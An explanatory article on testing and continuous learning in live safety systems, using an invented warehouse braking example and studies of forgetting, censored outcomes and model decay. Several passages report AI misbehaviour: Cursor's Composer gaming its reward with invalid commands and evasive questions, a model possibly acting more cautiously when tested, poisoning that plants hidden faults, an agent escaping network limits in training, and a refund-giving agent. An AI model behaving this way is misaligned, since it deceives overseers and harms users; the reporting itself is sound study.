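# Continuous learning and the testing of algorithm changes in live safety systems

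## What a live safety system is and what counts as changing it

A production safety system is an automated system in live use, rather than in testing, whose failure can let people come to harm. Many of these systems now contain a model, which is a mathematical function that developers fit to example data instead of writing it out rule by rule. Developers continue to change these systems after people have begun to rely on them, by retraining the model on newer data, adjusting a setting or correcting the code around it. In some systems, the model also updates itself from the data it receives in service, which engineers call continuous (or continual) learning. Any of these changes can improve the protection, but it can also remove protection that worked the day before, while the system looks the same from outside. This is the reason for testing a change before it goes live and telling the people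 who depend on the system what has changed.

Automatic emergency braking in a car is a familiar example. Cameras or radar supply the data, and software estimates whether the car is about to hit something and applies the brakes if the driver has not. Diagnostic programs protect people more slowly, by flagging signs of disease in medical images. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) discusses a program that searches chest CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. A newer example is the request classifier, a program that checks each request before it reaches an AI model such as a chatbot and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

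*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, lists collision avoidance and diagnostic imaging as safety-critical systems. It does not list request classifiers, though they fit the definition above. A classifier failure causes harm when someone obtains a dangerous answer and acts on it, so the failure may leave no visible trace at the time.

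The committee defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when that risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting. No system has zero risk, and a braking function that sometimes fails can still be safe by this definition. An update can make it unsafe just by making an existing kind of failure more common.

### An invented example: 200 warehouse trucks

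The arithmetic from here on uses an invented warehouse company and invented figures. The company runs 200 trucks, each with a camera function that brakes the truck when a person is in its path. A demand is an occasion when a safety system should act, which here means a person is in front of a moving truck. Each truck meets 5 demands a day, so the fleet meets 1,000. A miss is a demand on which the function fails to brake. The current version misses 1 demand in 1,000, or about one a day across the fleet. A false alarm occurs when the function brakes the truck but nobody is in its path.

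An injury requires both the camera and the driver to fail, so one miss a day by the camera need not lead to one injury a day. How much protection the driver adds depends on whether the two tend to fail together. A dim aisle or a stack of pallets can hide a person from both, and on those occasions the driver helps less than her ordinary record would suggest.

The model inside the function does not produce a yes or a no. From each image it computes a score between 0 and 1, which is higher the more strongly the image resembles training images with a person in the way. A separate line of code compares that score with a threshold and applies the brakes if the score reaches it. A person half hidden behind a pallet might score 0.55, and so might a coat on a hook. With the threshold at 0.5 the truck brakes for both; with the threshold at 0.6 it brakes for neither. Suppose that the current setting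 is 0.5 and that the scores fall out like this (these figures are invented too):

| Threshold | Misses per day, fleet | False alarms per day, fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 120 |
| 0.5 (current) | 1 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 15 |

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer needs better scores, which require a better model or a better camera. The National Academies committee describes the same tradeoff for a detector that checks whether a system is still within its intended operating conditions, where designers look for a setting that catches essentially every departure with a false-alarm rate people can accept.

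False alarms are a safety risk as well as an inconvenience, so lowering the threshold in the table until the misses almost vanish may not make the system safer. A truck that stops hard for no reason can shed its load, and drivers who get a false alarm every other shift may start to disregard the function or look for ways to switch it off. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) lists both alert fatigue and users' dismissal of the system among the risks of AI in clinical work.

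### The parts that decide

An algorithm change is any change that can alter the system's decisions. The model is only one place to make one. The parts that matter are:

- the weights, which are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts;
- the thresholds that turn scores into actions;
- the configuration, such as the speed above which the braking function is active;
- the prompts, which are written instructions to a language model, for instance the text that tells a request classifier what counts as dangerous;
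- the data feeds, meaning everything that comes in, from the make of the camera to the fields of a patient record;
- the code around the model, which crops the image on the way in and passes the brake command on the way out.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to the size of its effect. Raising the warehouse threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 takes one line and no retraining, but it multiplies the misses by five on every truck that receives it. A retrained model may differ from its predecessor in millions of weights and still put nearly every image on the same side of the threshold. It may also classify many images differently, and nobody can tell which from the number of weights that changed. IMDRF gives the related example of a thermometer. The same underlying model can report a temperature in degrees, a category such as "normal" or "fever", or a positive or negative result, and each form of output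 may need a different evaluation. If somebody moves the fever line from 38 to 39 degrees, the temperature estimate stays just as accurate, but the device no longer flags patients in between.

American medical regulators also judge a change by its effect, not by how many lines of code it alters. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) restates the rule that a manufacturer must generally come back to the agency when a modification could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

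Some changes originate outside the developer's company. A developer may build a product on another company's general-purpose model, and IMDRF lists loss of performance after a change in such a model as a distinct risk. A hospital's record system may also label a field differently from what the developer expected, so someone has to remap the fields at installation. An error in that mapping would give the model wrong numbers even though its weights had not changed.

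### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) sets out the four usual steps for large language models. The developer trains the model on examples, then freezes it by fixing the weights and storing them as a version. The developer deploys the model to users only after evaluators have tested that version. González and colleagues describe much the same path for a radiology program, but theirs starts with collecting and annotating images and includes a regulator's approval between evaluation and deployment.

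An evaluation is of little use if the model was developed using the test answers. The FDA therefore distinguishes between training, tuning and test data. Developers use training data to set the model's weights and tuning data to choose between a few candidate models, but they use test data for neither. The agency also generally wants test data to come from several sites that did not supply the training or tuning data, since a program can do well on scans from the hospital where it was developed and badly elsewhere.

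The freeze is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens during it, but it ensures that the system used is the one that was tested. A result such as "1 miss in 1,000 demands" describes one particular function, and it applies to the warehouse's trucks tomorrow only if they still run that function. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative applies this to the government institutes that test AI models for dangerous capabilities. An institute's report describes what the public will use only because the model tested and the model released are identical. The report remains valid until the next update, when the institute can test again.

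Freezing the weights is not enough if someone can still edit the threshold, the prompt or the data feed after the evaluation, so a careful developer freezes the whole combination and assigns it a version number. Even then, the conditions in which the system is used can change. The National Academies committee gives the example of an imaging system that developers train at a university hospital and then install where most patients are veterans or rural residents. Its error rate can rise even though the function is unchanged, because cases that used to be rare have become common.

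### Locked, retrained or always learning

A locked model applies the same function every time it is used, although its output for the same input can still vary between runs if it has a random element, as many chatbots do. With scheduled retraining, the model stays locked between releases. The developer trains each new version away from live use, freezes it, tests it and releases it under its own version number. With continuous learning, the weights or decision rules change while people are using the system, and the changes take effect without the model first being frozen.

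The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the difference with an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, its weights differ from those the evaluators passed. Nobody decided to release a new version, and there is no single day when the evaluators' report stopped applying. This is true even if every update improved the assistant. Learning from live use can also introduce problems of its own.

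The FDA defines "continuous learning" differently from the way it is defined here, which can mislead readers. The FDA uses the term for modifications that software implements automatically, and calls a modification manual if a person has to act, review or decide. Under that definition, a warehouse system does continuous learning if it retrains itself every night, runs the result through a fixed test and, if it passes, installs it on the trucks by morning. Under the definitions used here, the same system does scheduled retraining at very short intervals, because each night's version is held fixed for a test before any truck runs it. The second distinction seems more useful for judging safety, because it depends on whether a test result exists for the function now in service.

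Continuous learning in this strict sense was still rare when these sources appeared. Healthcare Dive, reporting on the FDA's guidance in December 2024, described the AI devices then on the market as locked. Even retraining was uncommon. González and colleagues cite a 2024 count in which manufacturers reported updates with new data for only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices, though the count leaves out any unreported updates. The Oxford post of January 2026 described continual learning at scale as still some way off for the most advanced language models.

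Leaving a live safety system unchanged can also be unsafe. The National Academies committee argues that a system in an open environment will encounter things that were not in its training data, such as a new type of vehicle, and that such systems need an outer loop of collecting data and retraining. A warehouse creates the same kind of problem for the braking function when it gives staff new reflective clothing.

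Changes also differ in where they apply. A developer can send one new version to all 200 trucks, or a single site can have its own. IMDRF distinguishes two ways of fitting a device to a site. Customization means adjusting parameters within a range that the manufacturer has validated, as when a cold store with foggy air uses a threshold of 0.45 from the tested range. Localization means retraining the model on the site's own data, which produces a function that exists nowhere else. Either way, the fleet-wide figure of 1 miss in 1,000 may no longer hold at that site. After customization the developer should at least have a test result for the setting in use, but a localized model needs a new test.

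### Stored notes and documents

A system's behavior can change without any change to its weights. Many language-model products search a store of documents for passages relevant to a request and add them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Chatbots that "remember" a user's name work similarly, by placing saved notes in the input. In both cases the model is the same, but the added text can change its answer.

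The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes updating stored text from continual learning, mainly because problems in stored text are easier to fix. Someone can delete a harmful document, but no method reliably removes a harmful pattern that training has put into a model's weights. That is a good reason to prefer stored text where it is sufficient, but changes to it still need testing. For example, if a request classifier consults a written list of forbidden subjects and an engineer removes an entry, the model is still technically locked, but requests it blocked yesterday now go through. Because the edit can alter decisions, it counts as an algorithm change.

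### Developer, operator and regulator

The developer, called the manufacturer in medical rules, builds the system and makes the changes. The operator works with the system or supervises it in use, such as the truck driver, the radiologist, or the engineer who runs an AI platform. The regulator is the public authority, or a body acting for one, that decides whether the system may be sold or used. For medical devices, that is the FDA in the United States and a notified body in the European Union.

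Developers need to know how their system performs at sites they do not control. IMDRF points out that the manufacturer is legally responsible for monitoring a medical device, but in practice much of the data comes from the hospital. Developers also need a record of which version runs where, because without it they cannot trace a failure to its cause or go back to an earlier version.

The information operators need depends on how the system changes. For a model with no planned updates, IMDRF asks manufacturers to concentrate on its characteristics and performance at the start. For a model with separate updates, it suggests providing information at the time of each update, including whether the update required a regulator's approval. A model that updates itself has no such moment, so the draft suggests explaining how the updating works and what objectives or limits guide it. In every case,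 the operator should be able to understand what is expected of her. A truck driver, for example, has little use for the model's weights but needs to know if the system has stopped braking for people who are crouching.

The regulator needs evidence that the system is safe enough at the start and a way to know that later changes keep it that way. The FDA can review a change plan in advance, so the manufacturer does not have to seek a new review for each modification the plan covers.

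All three depend on identifying which system is in question. If a driver reports that her truck failed to brake, the report is of limited use until somebody establishes which weights, threshold and configuration the truck was running at the time.

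## How learning from live use goes wrong

A system that learns from live use is hard to investigate after a failure. If a truck fails to brake and its model's weights then change, the version that failed may no longer exist when investigators look for it. Such a system can also fail in ways that a locked model cannot.

The evidence for these failures is uneven. One company has described how its product's model learned to avoid bad feedback, and Microsoft once withdrew a chatbot because users had got it to post abuse. The evidence on forgetting, misreading prevented harm and agents that edit their own memory comes from experiments and simulations. The claims that a refusal threshold can slowly shift and that sites can drift apart when they learn separately still rest mostly on argument. Most of the experiments retrain a model in steps, away from live use. They are relevant to continuous learning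 because training changes the weights in the same way in both cases, but they cannot show how fast damage would build up in live use.

### New training overwrites old skills

Training changes a model's weights to reduce its errors on the current examples. If those examples are all of one kind, training can make the model worse on other kinds, because it doesn't count errors on them. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the invented warehouse company opens a cold store, and the braking model trains for a month on images of foggy aisles and people in thick coats. Its score for a person crouching in a bright aisle depends on many of the same weights, so it could fall from 0.7 to 0.4 even though nobody in the month's data was crouching. Results on recent images would improve throughout the month, and only a developer who still ran the old test cases would notice the loss.

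A language model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests also comes from training, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that no barrier separates the weights behind it from the model's other weights. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) measured how well this tendency survives harmless updates. They fine-tuned two openly available models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, by training the finished models further on narrower tasks. The tasks were writing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions, with 5,000 examples of each. They trained each model on the tasks in all six possible orders, then gave the models 240 harmful requests and used another model to judge the answers. Across the six orders, both models complied with more harmful requests than they had before fine-tuning.

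The loss of safety can grow with each update. In *SafeAnchor* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on three subject areas in turn. Its safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then to 61.5, then to 43.6, a larger drop each time.

Request classifiers can also lose what they learned in earlier training. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports on three that researchers fine-tuned on harmless data. Granite Guardian's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 85% to zero, and WildGuard's fell from 35% to 5%. The proposed explanation is that a model built only to classify requests encodes the difference between harmful and harmless in very few internal features, an encoding that is efficient but easy to destroy.

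Inspecting a model's internals may not reveal forgetting. As WildGuard lost most of its refusals, a measure of how well its internal states separated harmful from harmless requests rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01. The Oxford initiative hopes that engineers will one day check the mechanisms behind refusal after every batch of updates. Judging from WildGuard's case, such checks could supplement tests of the model's behavior but not replace them.

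Even safety updates can undo earlier ones. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes an experiment that patched Llama-2-7b against toxic language, then bias, then compliance with harmful requests. After the last patch, the model refused harmful requests well, but 85% to 93% of its outputs on the toxicity test were toxic.

The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 and compared two ways of using them. When they trained Mistral directly on model answers, including refusals, its rate of harmful compliance fell to 51.1 percentage points below the original model's, but its rate of refusing harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones rose by 53.4 points. Training the model to keep its original output scores on the same examples had smaller effects, cutting harmful compliance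 by 5.4 points and raising needless refusals by 5.1. The models' scores on code, summaries and science questions stayed about the same with replay, so a developer who watched only those scores would not have noticed the extra refusals. Other researchers try to limit the update itself. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) certify a region of weight values within which old performance holds.

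### A prevented accident looks like a false alarm

Suppose the braking function stops a truck and the person in front of it walks on unhurt. The log contains an image and a brake command but no record of a collision. If the developer treats collisions as the only proof of danger, this correct stop enters the training data as a false alarm. The outcome is censored, meaning the system's own action has hidden what would have happened without it.

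A reviewer who sees the person in the image can correct the truck's log. A hospital often has no equivalent check, because a patient's record doesn't show whether a death was prevented. In an invented example, a program warns staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate, and 100 patients show the same pattern of blood pressure and lab results. Staff respond to the warnings and save half of those who would have deteriorated.

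| | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the pattern | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded as deteriorating | 40 | 20 |
| Recorded as staying well | 60 | 80 |
| Risk that a new model learns from the record | 40% | 20% |

If the program warns staff at a risk of 30% or more, the original version warns them about all 100 patients. A version retrained on the right-hand column estimates the risk at 20% and gives no warnings, so 40 patients deteriorate in the next period instead of 20. A third version, trained on that period alone, would estimate the risk at 40% again and resume the warnings. The program would alternate between working and failing, and 20 more patients would deteriorate in each period when it failed.

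In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) described a dilemma for developers, who may damage a model by updating it but never get its best performance if they don't. They also found that the rate of false alarms was a more reliable sign of trouble than the AUC, a common summary score that can mislead in this situation. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient who will have the bad outcome higher than a random patient who will not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

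Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the process on the records of 130,000 patients. In one experiment, they divided intensive-care admissions to a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019 into ten equal periods. They trained a model on one period to predict death and simulated its deployment in the next. They changed a fraction of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if staff had acted on the warning and saved the patient. Then they retrained the model on the altered records and repeated these steps.

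The researchers began with a fraction of only 5% and set the threshold so that the model caught 90% of deaths. After one retraining, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and specificity, the share of survivors for whom the model correctly gives no warning, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. For every 1,000 patients who would survive anyway, false alarms rose from 560 to 730. Performance then levelled off after a round or two. The team published its final version in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the loss of specificity after one retraining as 9% to 39%.

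Part of the drop may come from the assumption that staff neglect some patients because the program gave no warning. To represent these patients, Vaid and colleagues also changed the recorded outcome to death for 1% of the patients correctly predicted to be "low risk". In an illustrative group of 1,000 patients with 100 deaths, this adds about 4 deaths to the record, while successful warnings remove 4 or 5. The added deaths are among patients who looked healthy, which makes them especially misleading training data for a model that has to catch 90% of deaths.

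Even a locked model can damage data in this way, making a hospital's records less useful for developing later models. In another simulation, Vaid and colleagues assumed that a hospital was already using a model to predict kidney injury, which often precedes death, and trained a separate model on its records to predict death. The new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 if 5% of the correct kidney warnings had worked, and to 0.54 if half had.

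Measurements from CHARTwatch, a program that has predicted deterioration on medical wards at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020, suggest a smaller effect. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts with surveys and chart reviews, then simulated retraining with the rates they observed. About 10% of correct alerts seemed to prevent the outcome. At that rate, each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, though the losses added up over time. Vaid and colleagues found a much larger drop at a rate of 5%. The studies used different patients and models, so a hospital would probably have to estimate the effect for its own system.

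They also differ on the remedy. Colacci and colleagues suggest leaving out patients who had an alert but stayed well, since nobody can tell whether the alert saved them. Vaid and colleagues tried leaving out patients whose predictions staff had acted on and, separately, adding a field that marked those patients. Neither approach restored the lost specificity.

Censored outcomes can also lead a hospital to retrain a model that is working. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulates a model whose true performance stays constant while staff respond to more of its alerts. When the probability of treatment had risen by 0.16, the measured share of bad outcomes that the model caught was wrong by about 40%, and the measured share of alerts that were correct was wrong by about 65%. A manager who saw those figures might have the model retrained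 on the altered records and end up with a worse one. Staff responses to alerts do not distort the share of patients without an alert who stay well, as long as the model influences staff only through its alerts.

Hospital records contained censored outcomes long before hospitals used machine learning. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) used records from King's College Hospital in London to test how well single measurements predicted death within 24 hours. Low haemoglobin, which can mean that a patient is bleeding, predicted death no better than chance, while age did much better. Doctors can treat bleeding but not age, so a model trained on such records could direct staff toward the patients they are least able to help. The comparison was deliberately crude, and haemoglobin may also predict badly because many people with low values are in no immediate danger.

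### Learning from approval

Some systems learn from how users react instead of from recorded outcomes. Cursor, a program for writing code, has a feature called Tab that suggests the user's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it by reinforcement learning, which scores each action with a number called a reward and makes high-scoring actions more likely. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

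0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive only when *p* exceeds 0.25, so training pushes the model to show suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The developer sets that threshold by choosing the size of the penalty.

A chatbot that learns from user satisfaction isn't penalized for answering a dangerous request. An answer satisfies people who intend harm as much as anyone else, while a refusal annoys people. Nothing in that reward stops the system from drifting until it answers everything. The Oxford initiative describes how this could happen without any attack. Most users who object to a refusal are legitimate, such as security professionals or developers trying to finish a task. Over thousands of conversations, the model learns that objections usually come from people it should have helped, and it refuses less often.

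The warehouse table shows why the drift would look like progress. At a threshold of 0.5, the fleet has 40 false alarms and 1 miss a day. At 0.6, it has 15 false alarms and 5 misses. If drivers reported every error, moving to 0.6 would cut complaints from 41 a day to 20, even though there would be five times as many misses. In practice the drop in complaints would be even larger, because a driver who brakes in time may not notice that the function did nothing.

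No company appears to have reported that continuous learning moved a safety system's refusal threshold in this way. A related case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it made the chatbot too eager to please. Testing more often may not be enough to catch the drift, since a model that learns from every interaction also learns from the tests. The Oxford initiative warns that such a model could learn to recognize the formal, systematic style of an evaluation and behave more cautiously during tests than with ordinary users.

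### What Cursor found in its own product

Cursor's accounts are unusually detailed for a commercial product. Cursor's Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025, and the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They do not mention any tests before each release.

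*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands for the user. Cursor collects user reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours. Because Cursor tests each version before releasing it, this counts as scheduled retraining.

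Cursor compared versions of Composer by giving them to different users at the same time. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. But training also produced two unintended behaviors. Composer often has to issue commands to other software, for instance to open a file, and Cursor had been discarding training examples in which such a command was invalid. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts then earned no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. A braking model that can report camera faults could learn something similar if its developer discarded every image with a camera fault.

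The other behavior was harder to recognize. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty on a risky task by asking the user a question instead of writing code. This resembled good practice, since asking is often right when a request is unclear, but the share of conversations with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

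Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each trick the model learns works like a bug report. That is plausible for code, where the person giving the feedback usually suffers from a bad result, but less so for many safety systems. Someone who gets a dangerous request past a classifier has no reason to complain, and a patient whose illness a program missed may not know for months. Composer is not a production safety system in the sense used here, and a company that builds such a system should expect less help from its users in finding these faults.

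### Poisoned input

Data poisoning means giving a system false or malicious examples so that it learns the wrong behavior. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft took it offline within a day because it was posting racist and abusive messages, which the company blamed on a coordinated attack by some users. Users got some of the worst messages by telling Tay to repeat their words, so the case is weaker evidence about learning than its fame suggests.

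Experiments have since tested poisoning directly. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two language models on mathematics problems, sentences labeled by sentiment, and code. The models became easier to misuse even when the data was harmless, and more so when the researchers mixed in harmful examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes from scratch. About 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in each, although the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They did not study learning from live use, but their result gives reason to doubt that a large volume of honest traffic will dilute a small amount of bad data.

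Poisoning doesn't require technical skill or even much malice. If the warehouse's braking function learned from a "false alarm" button, a dozen drivers who found the braking irritating could press the button after every stop, including stops that protected somebody. The training process could not distinguish their reports from sincere ones.

### Sites that learn separately

If each site's copy of a system learns from its own data, the copies gradually become different systems. Even before it learns anything, the same software can have different effects at different sites. Logan Ellis and colleagues cite a randomized trial of kidney injury alerts in which, at non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients died in the group with alerts and 8.6% in the group without. The trial as a whole found no benefit to patients. A program that learned from outcomes would learn different things at different hospitals.

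The order of updates can matter too. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that the loss of safety depended on the order of the three tasks, and that much of the variation appeared after the last one. Two sites that train on the same material in different orders could therefore end up with different levels of protection. The *SafeAnchor* experiments found less variation, with final safety scores between 40.5 and 44.9 whatever the order. Neither study followed sites learning from live use, so it is unknown how quickly their protection would diverge.

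A bad site is also harder to find when each site learns separately. Suppose the warehouse company has ten sites, each with 100 demands a day. At 1 miss per 1,000 demands, the expected count at each site is 3 misses in 30 days, or 6 if the miss rate doubles. But an unchanged site has about an 8% chance of 6 or more misses in a month, and the chance that at least one of ten unchanged sites reaches that count is nearly 60%. Monthly counts would therefore not reliably distinguish a site that had become dangerous from one that had been unlucky. If all ten sites ran one version, a doubling of its miss rate would raise the expected total from 30 misses to 60, which is hard to mistake for chance.

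### Agents that rewrite their own memory and tools

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, usually by running other software. Some agents also save notes on what worked and write small programs to reuse. Their later decisions then depend on material that no developer wrote or tested, even if the model's weights never change.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) named the resulting problems "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They examined agents that changed their own weights, memory, tools or working procedures. Agents became less safe as they accumulated memories of past tasks, and some created tools with security flaws and later reused them. In one of their examples, a customer-service agent's records show that refunds lead to high ratings, so it starts offering refunds that nobody has asked for. The agent is again learning from approval, but the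 lesson is stored in its notes instead of its weights. The findings come from experiments, not from reports of agents in commercial service.

An engineer can delete a harmful note only after someone finds it. A note saying that refunds please customers is true and looks harmless. The harm comes from how the agent uses it, so a reviewer who reads the notes one by one may approve them all.

### Training can act on the world

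Things can go wrong before release even when a developer trains new versions of an agent away from live use. An agent in training practices by running real commands, which can have effects outside the training environment. In September 2026 the Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's account of an agent that had got past limits on its network access during a training run. OpenAI stopped the run.

A test before release would have come too late for an event like this, since the agent acted before there was a finished version to test. Returning to earlier weights would not undo it either, because any effects outside the model would remain. Limits on what such agents can reach therefore have to work from the first day of training.

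## Deciding how much a system may learn in service

Developers have four broad options for how much a safety system may learn. They can lock the model, retrain it on a schedule and test each version before release, let it learn in service within fixed bounds, or let it learn without restriction. Each successive option lets the system adapt faster but leaves less test evidence about the function people rely on.

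A locked model's test results stay valid, and investigators can rerun the function that failed, but the model cannot adapt when conditions change. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki et al., 2026) reports that locking is still the norm in medicine, where the FDA had cleared or authorized over 1,500 AI devices by June 2026.

Scheduled retraining lets a system learn from new data while each version is still tested before release. The developer has to collect and label the data and pay to test every version, and the system grows out of date between releases. Cursor updates Composer this way. In an experiment by Afdideh and colleagues, software retrained a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and checked each version on the same 4,067 patients. The original model caught 72.3% of sepsis cases. After the researchers contaminated the training data with records from another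 hospital, a new version caught 70.2%. That was above the fixed minimum but below the original by more than the 1.5 points allowed, so the software referred the version for clinical review instead of approving it. A model learning directly from the same records would have started using the worse weights at once.

With bounded learning, the system adapts while people use it, but only within limits that the developer has tested or analyzed in advance. A braking function might adjust its own threshold between 0.4 and 0.5. Raising the threshold increases misses and reduces false alarms, so tests at 0.4 and 0.5 cover every setting in between. A model with millions of weights has no such endpoints to test, and methods for dealing with this are still at the research stage. The limits can also rule out an update that the system needs.

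A system that learns without restriction adapts fastest and can respond to changes nobody planned for, but it can also learn something harmful that affects users before anyone notices. Commercial services use such learning where one mistake does little harm and the result is soon visible. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that matches drivers to passengers and learns from the outcomes. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, report that it let drivers complete millions more rides and brought in over $30 million in extra revenue each year. A poor match may waste a few minutes, which is far less serious than a truck failing to brake.

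### Why a fixed model decays

Behdin and colleagues make the strongest case for learning in service. They argue that when a reinforcement learning system still receives a reward signal after release, and its surroundings are too complex for it to handle perfectly, the best system never stops learning. They contrast this with a checkers program that has solved the game and so could not improve its results by learning more.

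They give four reasons why a fixed system gets worse, and all four could occur in the warehouse. The system's own actions can change its surroundings, for instance if drivers rely on the automatic brakes and take corners faster. Conditions also change for outside reasons, such as a scratch on a camera lens. The company may change what it wants, perhaps by requiring the trucks to brake for inspection robots as well as people. Finally, situations arise that were not in the training data, such as a worker carrying a large mirror that hides her from the camera.

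Even when a robot arm repeats one task, its joints wear and its accuracy drifts. Behdin and colleagues simulated a pendulum with a rusting joint. A fixed policy, or rule for choosing actions, failed as friction built up, while one that kept learning maintained its performance.

Thorough testing before release does not prevent this kind of decay. Behdin and colleagues reject the view that fixed policies are safer, arguing that a fixed policy either degrades unsafely or needs people to step in, which carries its own risks. They recommend monitoring a learning system continuously and keeping a fallback policy ready in case the system behaves unexpectedly.

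### Whether tested releases can keep up

Decaying performance is a good reason to update a system, but the updates can be tested releases. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way of learning, but object that people decide when and how it happens and that performance falls between retrainings. Yet one of their main examples of success, Cursor Tab, improved through frequent separate releases.

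The size of the loss depends on how fast the system decays. Suppose the warehouse fleet has 1 miss a day just after a release, and the daily figure rises steadily by 0.1 each month. Without any decay, the fleet would have 90 misses in 90 days. Decay adds the following:

| Time between releases | Extra misses per 90 days |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 54 |
| 3 months | 13.5 |
| 1 month | 4.5 |
| 1 week | 1 |

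If preparing and testing a release takes two weeks, each version is two weeks out of date when it arrives, which adds about 4 misses to every row. A system that learned perfectly from live use would avoid all of these misses. But suppose it learned the wrong lesson and missed 5 people a day, as the trucks do at a threshold of 0.6. The 4 extra misses a day would wipe out its advantage over quarterly releases within five days. Unless the company could spot a bad update that quickly, it would do better with quarterly releases.

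Some changes are too sudden for scheduled updates. If all the staff get new reflective jackets on a Monday, the miss rate could jump that morning. But the company knows about the jackets in advance, so it can photograph people in them and test the model before anyone wears them to work. When a change comes without warning, the company can slow the trucks until a new version is ready.

It also has to detect when the model is decaying. Afdideh and colleagues tested a statistical measure of whether new patients differ from those used to develop a model. With batches of 500 patients, it flagged every batch from a second hospital and raised no false alarms on batches from the first. With smaller batches, it missed some differences. The measure compares only the inputs, so it cannot detect a change in what those inputs mean, such as when a new treatment makes an old warning sign less serious.

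Behdin and colleagues limit their case for learning in service to systems with a reward signal that developers can trust, and their examples of reliable feedback are click rates, revenue and accepted suggestions. Few safety systems have feedback this reliable, because a prevented collision can look like a false alarm and a dangerous answer can satisfy the person who asked for it.

Behdin and colleagues also advise developers to treat saved models as evolving rather than as separate versions. In a safety system, this could leave investigators without the version that failed. Tested releases therefore seem the better way to deal with model decay when the developer can test updates faster than the world changes.

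### Keeping updates inside a certified region

Where a system does have to adapt between releases, the developer can work out in advance how far the weights may move without losing a required skill. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call a region of weights with this property a locally invariant domain. Let θ stand for the current weights and φ for a measure of error, such as one minus the accuracy. A connected region *T* that contains θ qualifies, for an error limit δ, if

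average of φ(θ′) ≤ δ for every set of weights θ′ in *T*.

The average is taken over the whole range of cases in the original task. A region containing only the current weights would qualify but would allow no learning, so the method searches for the largest region it can find.

To make the search manageable, the method uses a box, which gives each weight a lowest and a highest permitted value. For example, a toy braking model has two weights, currently 0.5 and 0.4. For one image of a person, it multiplies the first weight by 1 and the second by 0.5, then adds the results to get a score of 0.7. The truck brakes when the score is 0.5 or above. If the box lets the first weight range from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.3 to 0.5, the lowest possible score is 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, so the truck brakes for this image with any weights in the box.

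If training on live data proposed weights of 0.2 and 0.45, the score would be 0.425 and the truck would not brake. The method moves the first weight back to 0.4, the nearest permitted value, and leaves the second unchanged. This step, called a projection, raises the score to 0.625, and the truck brakes.

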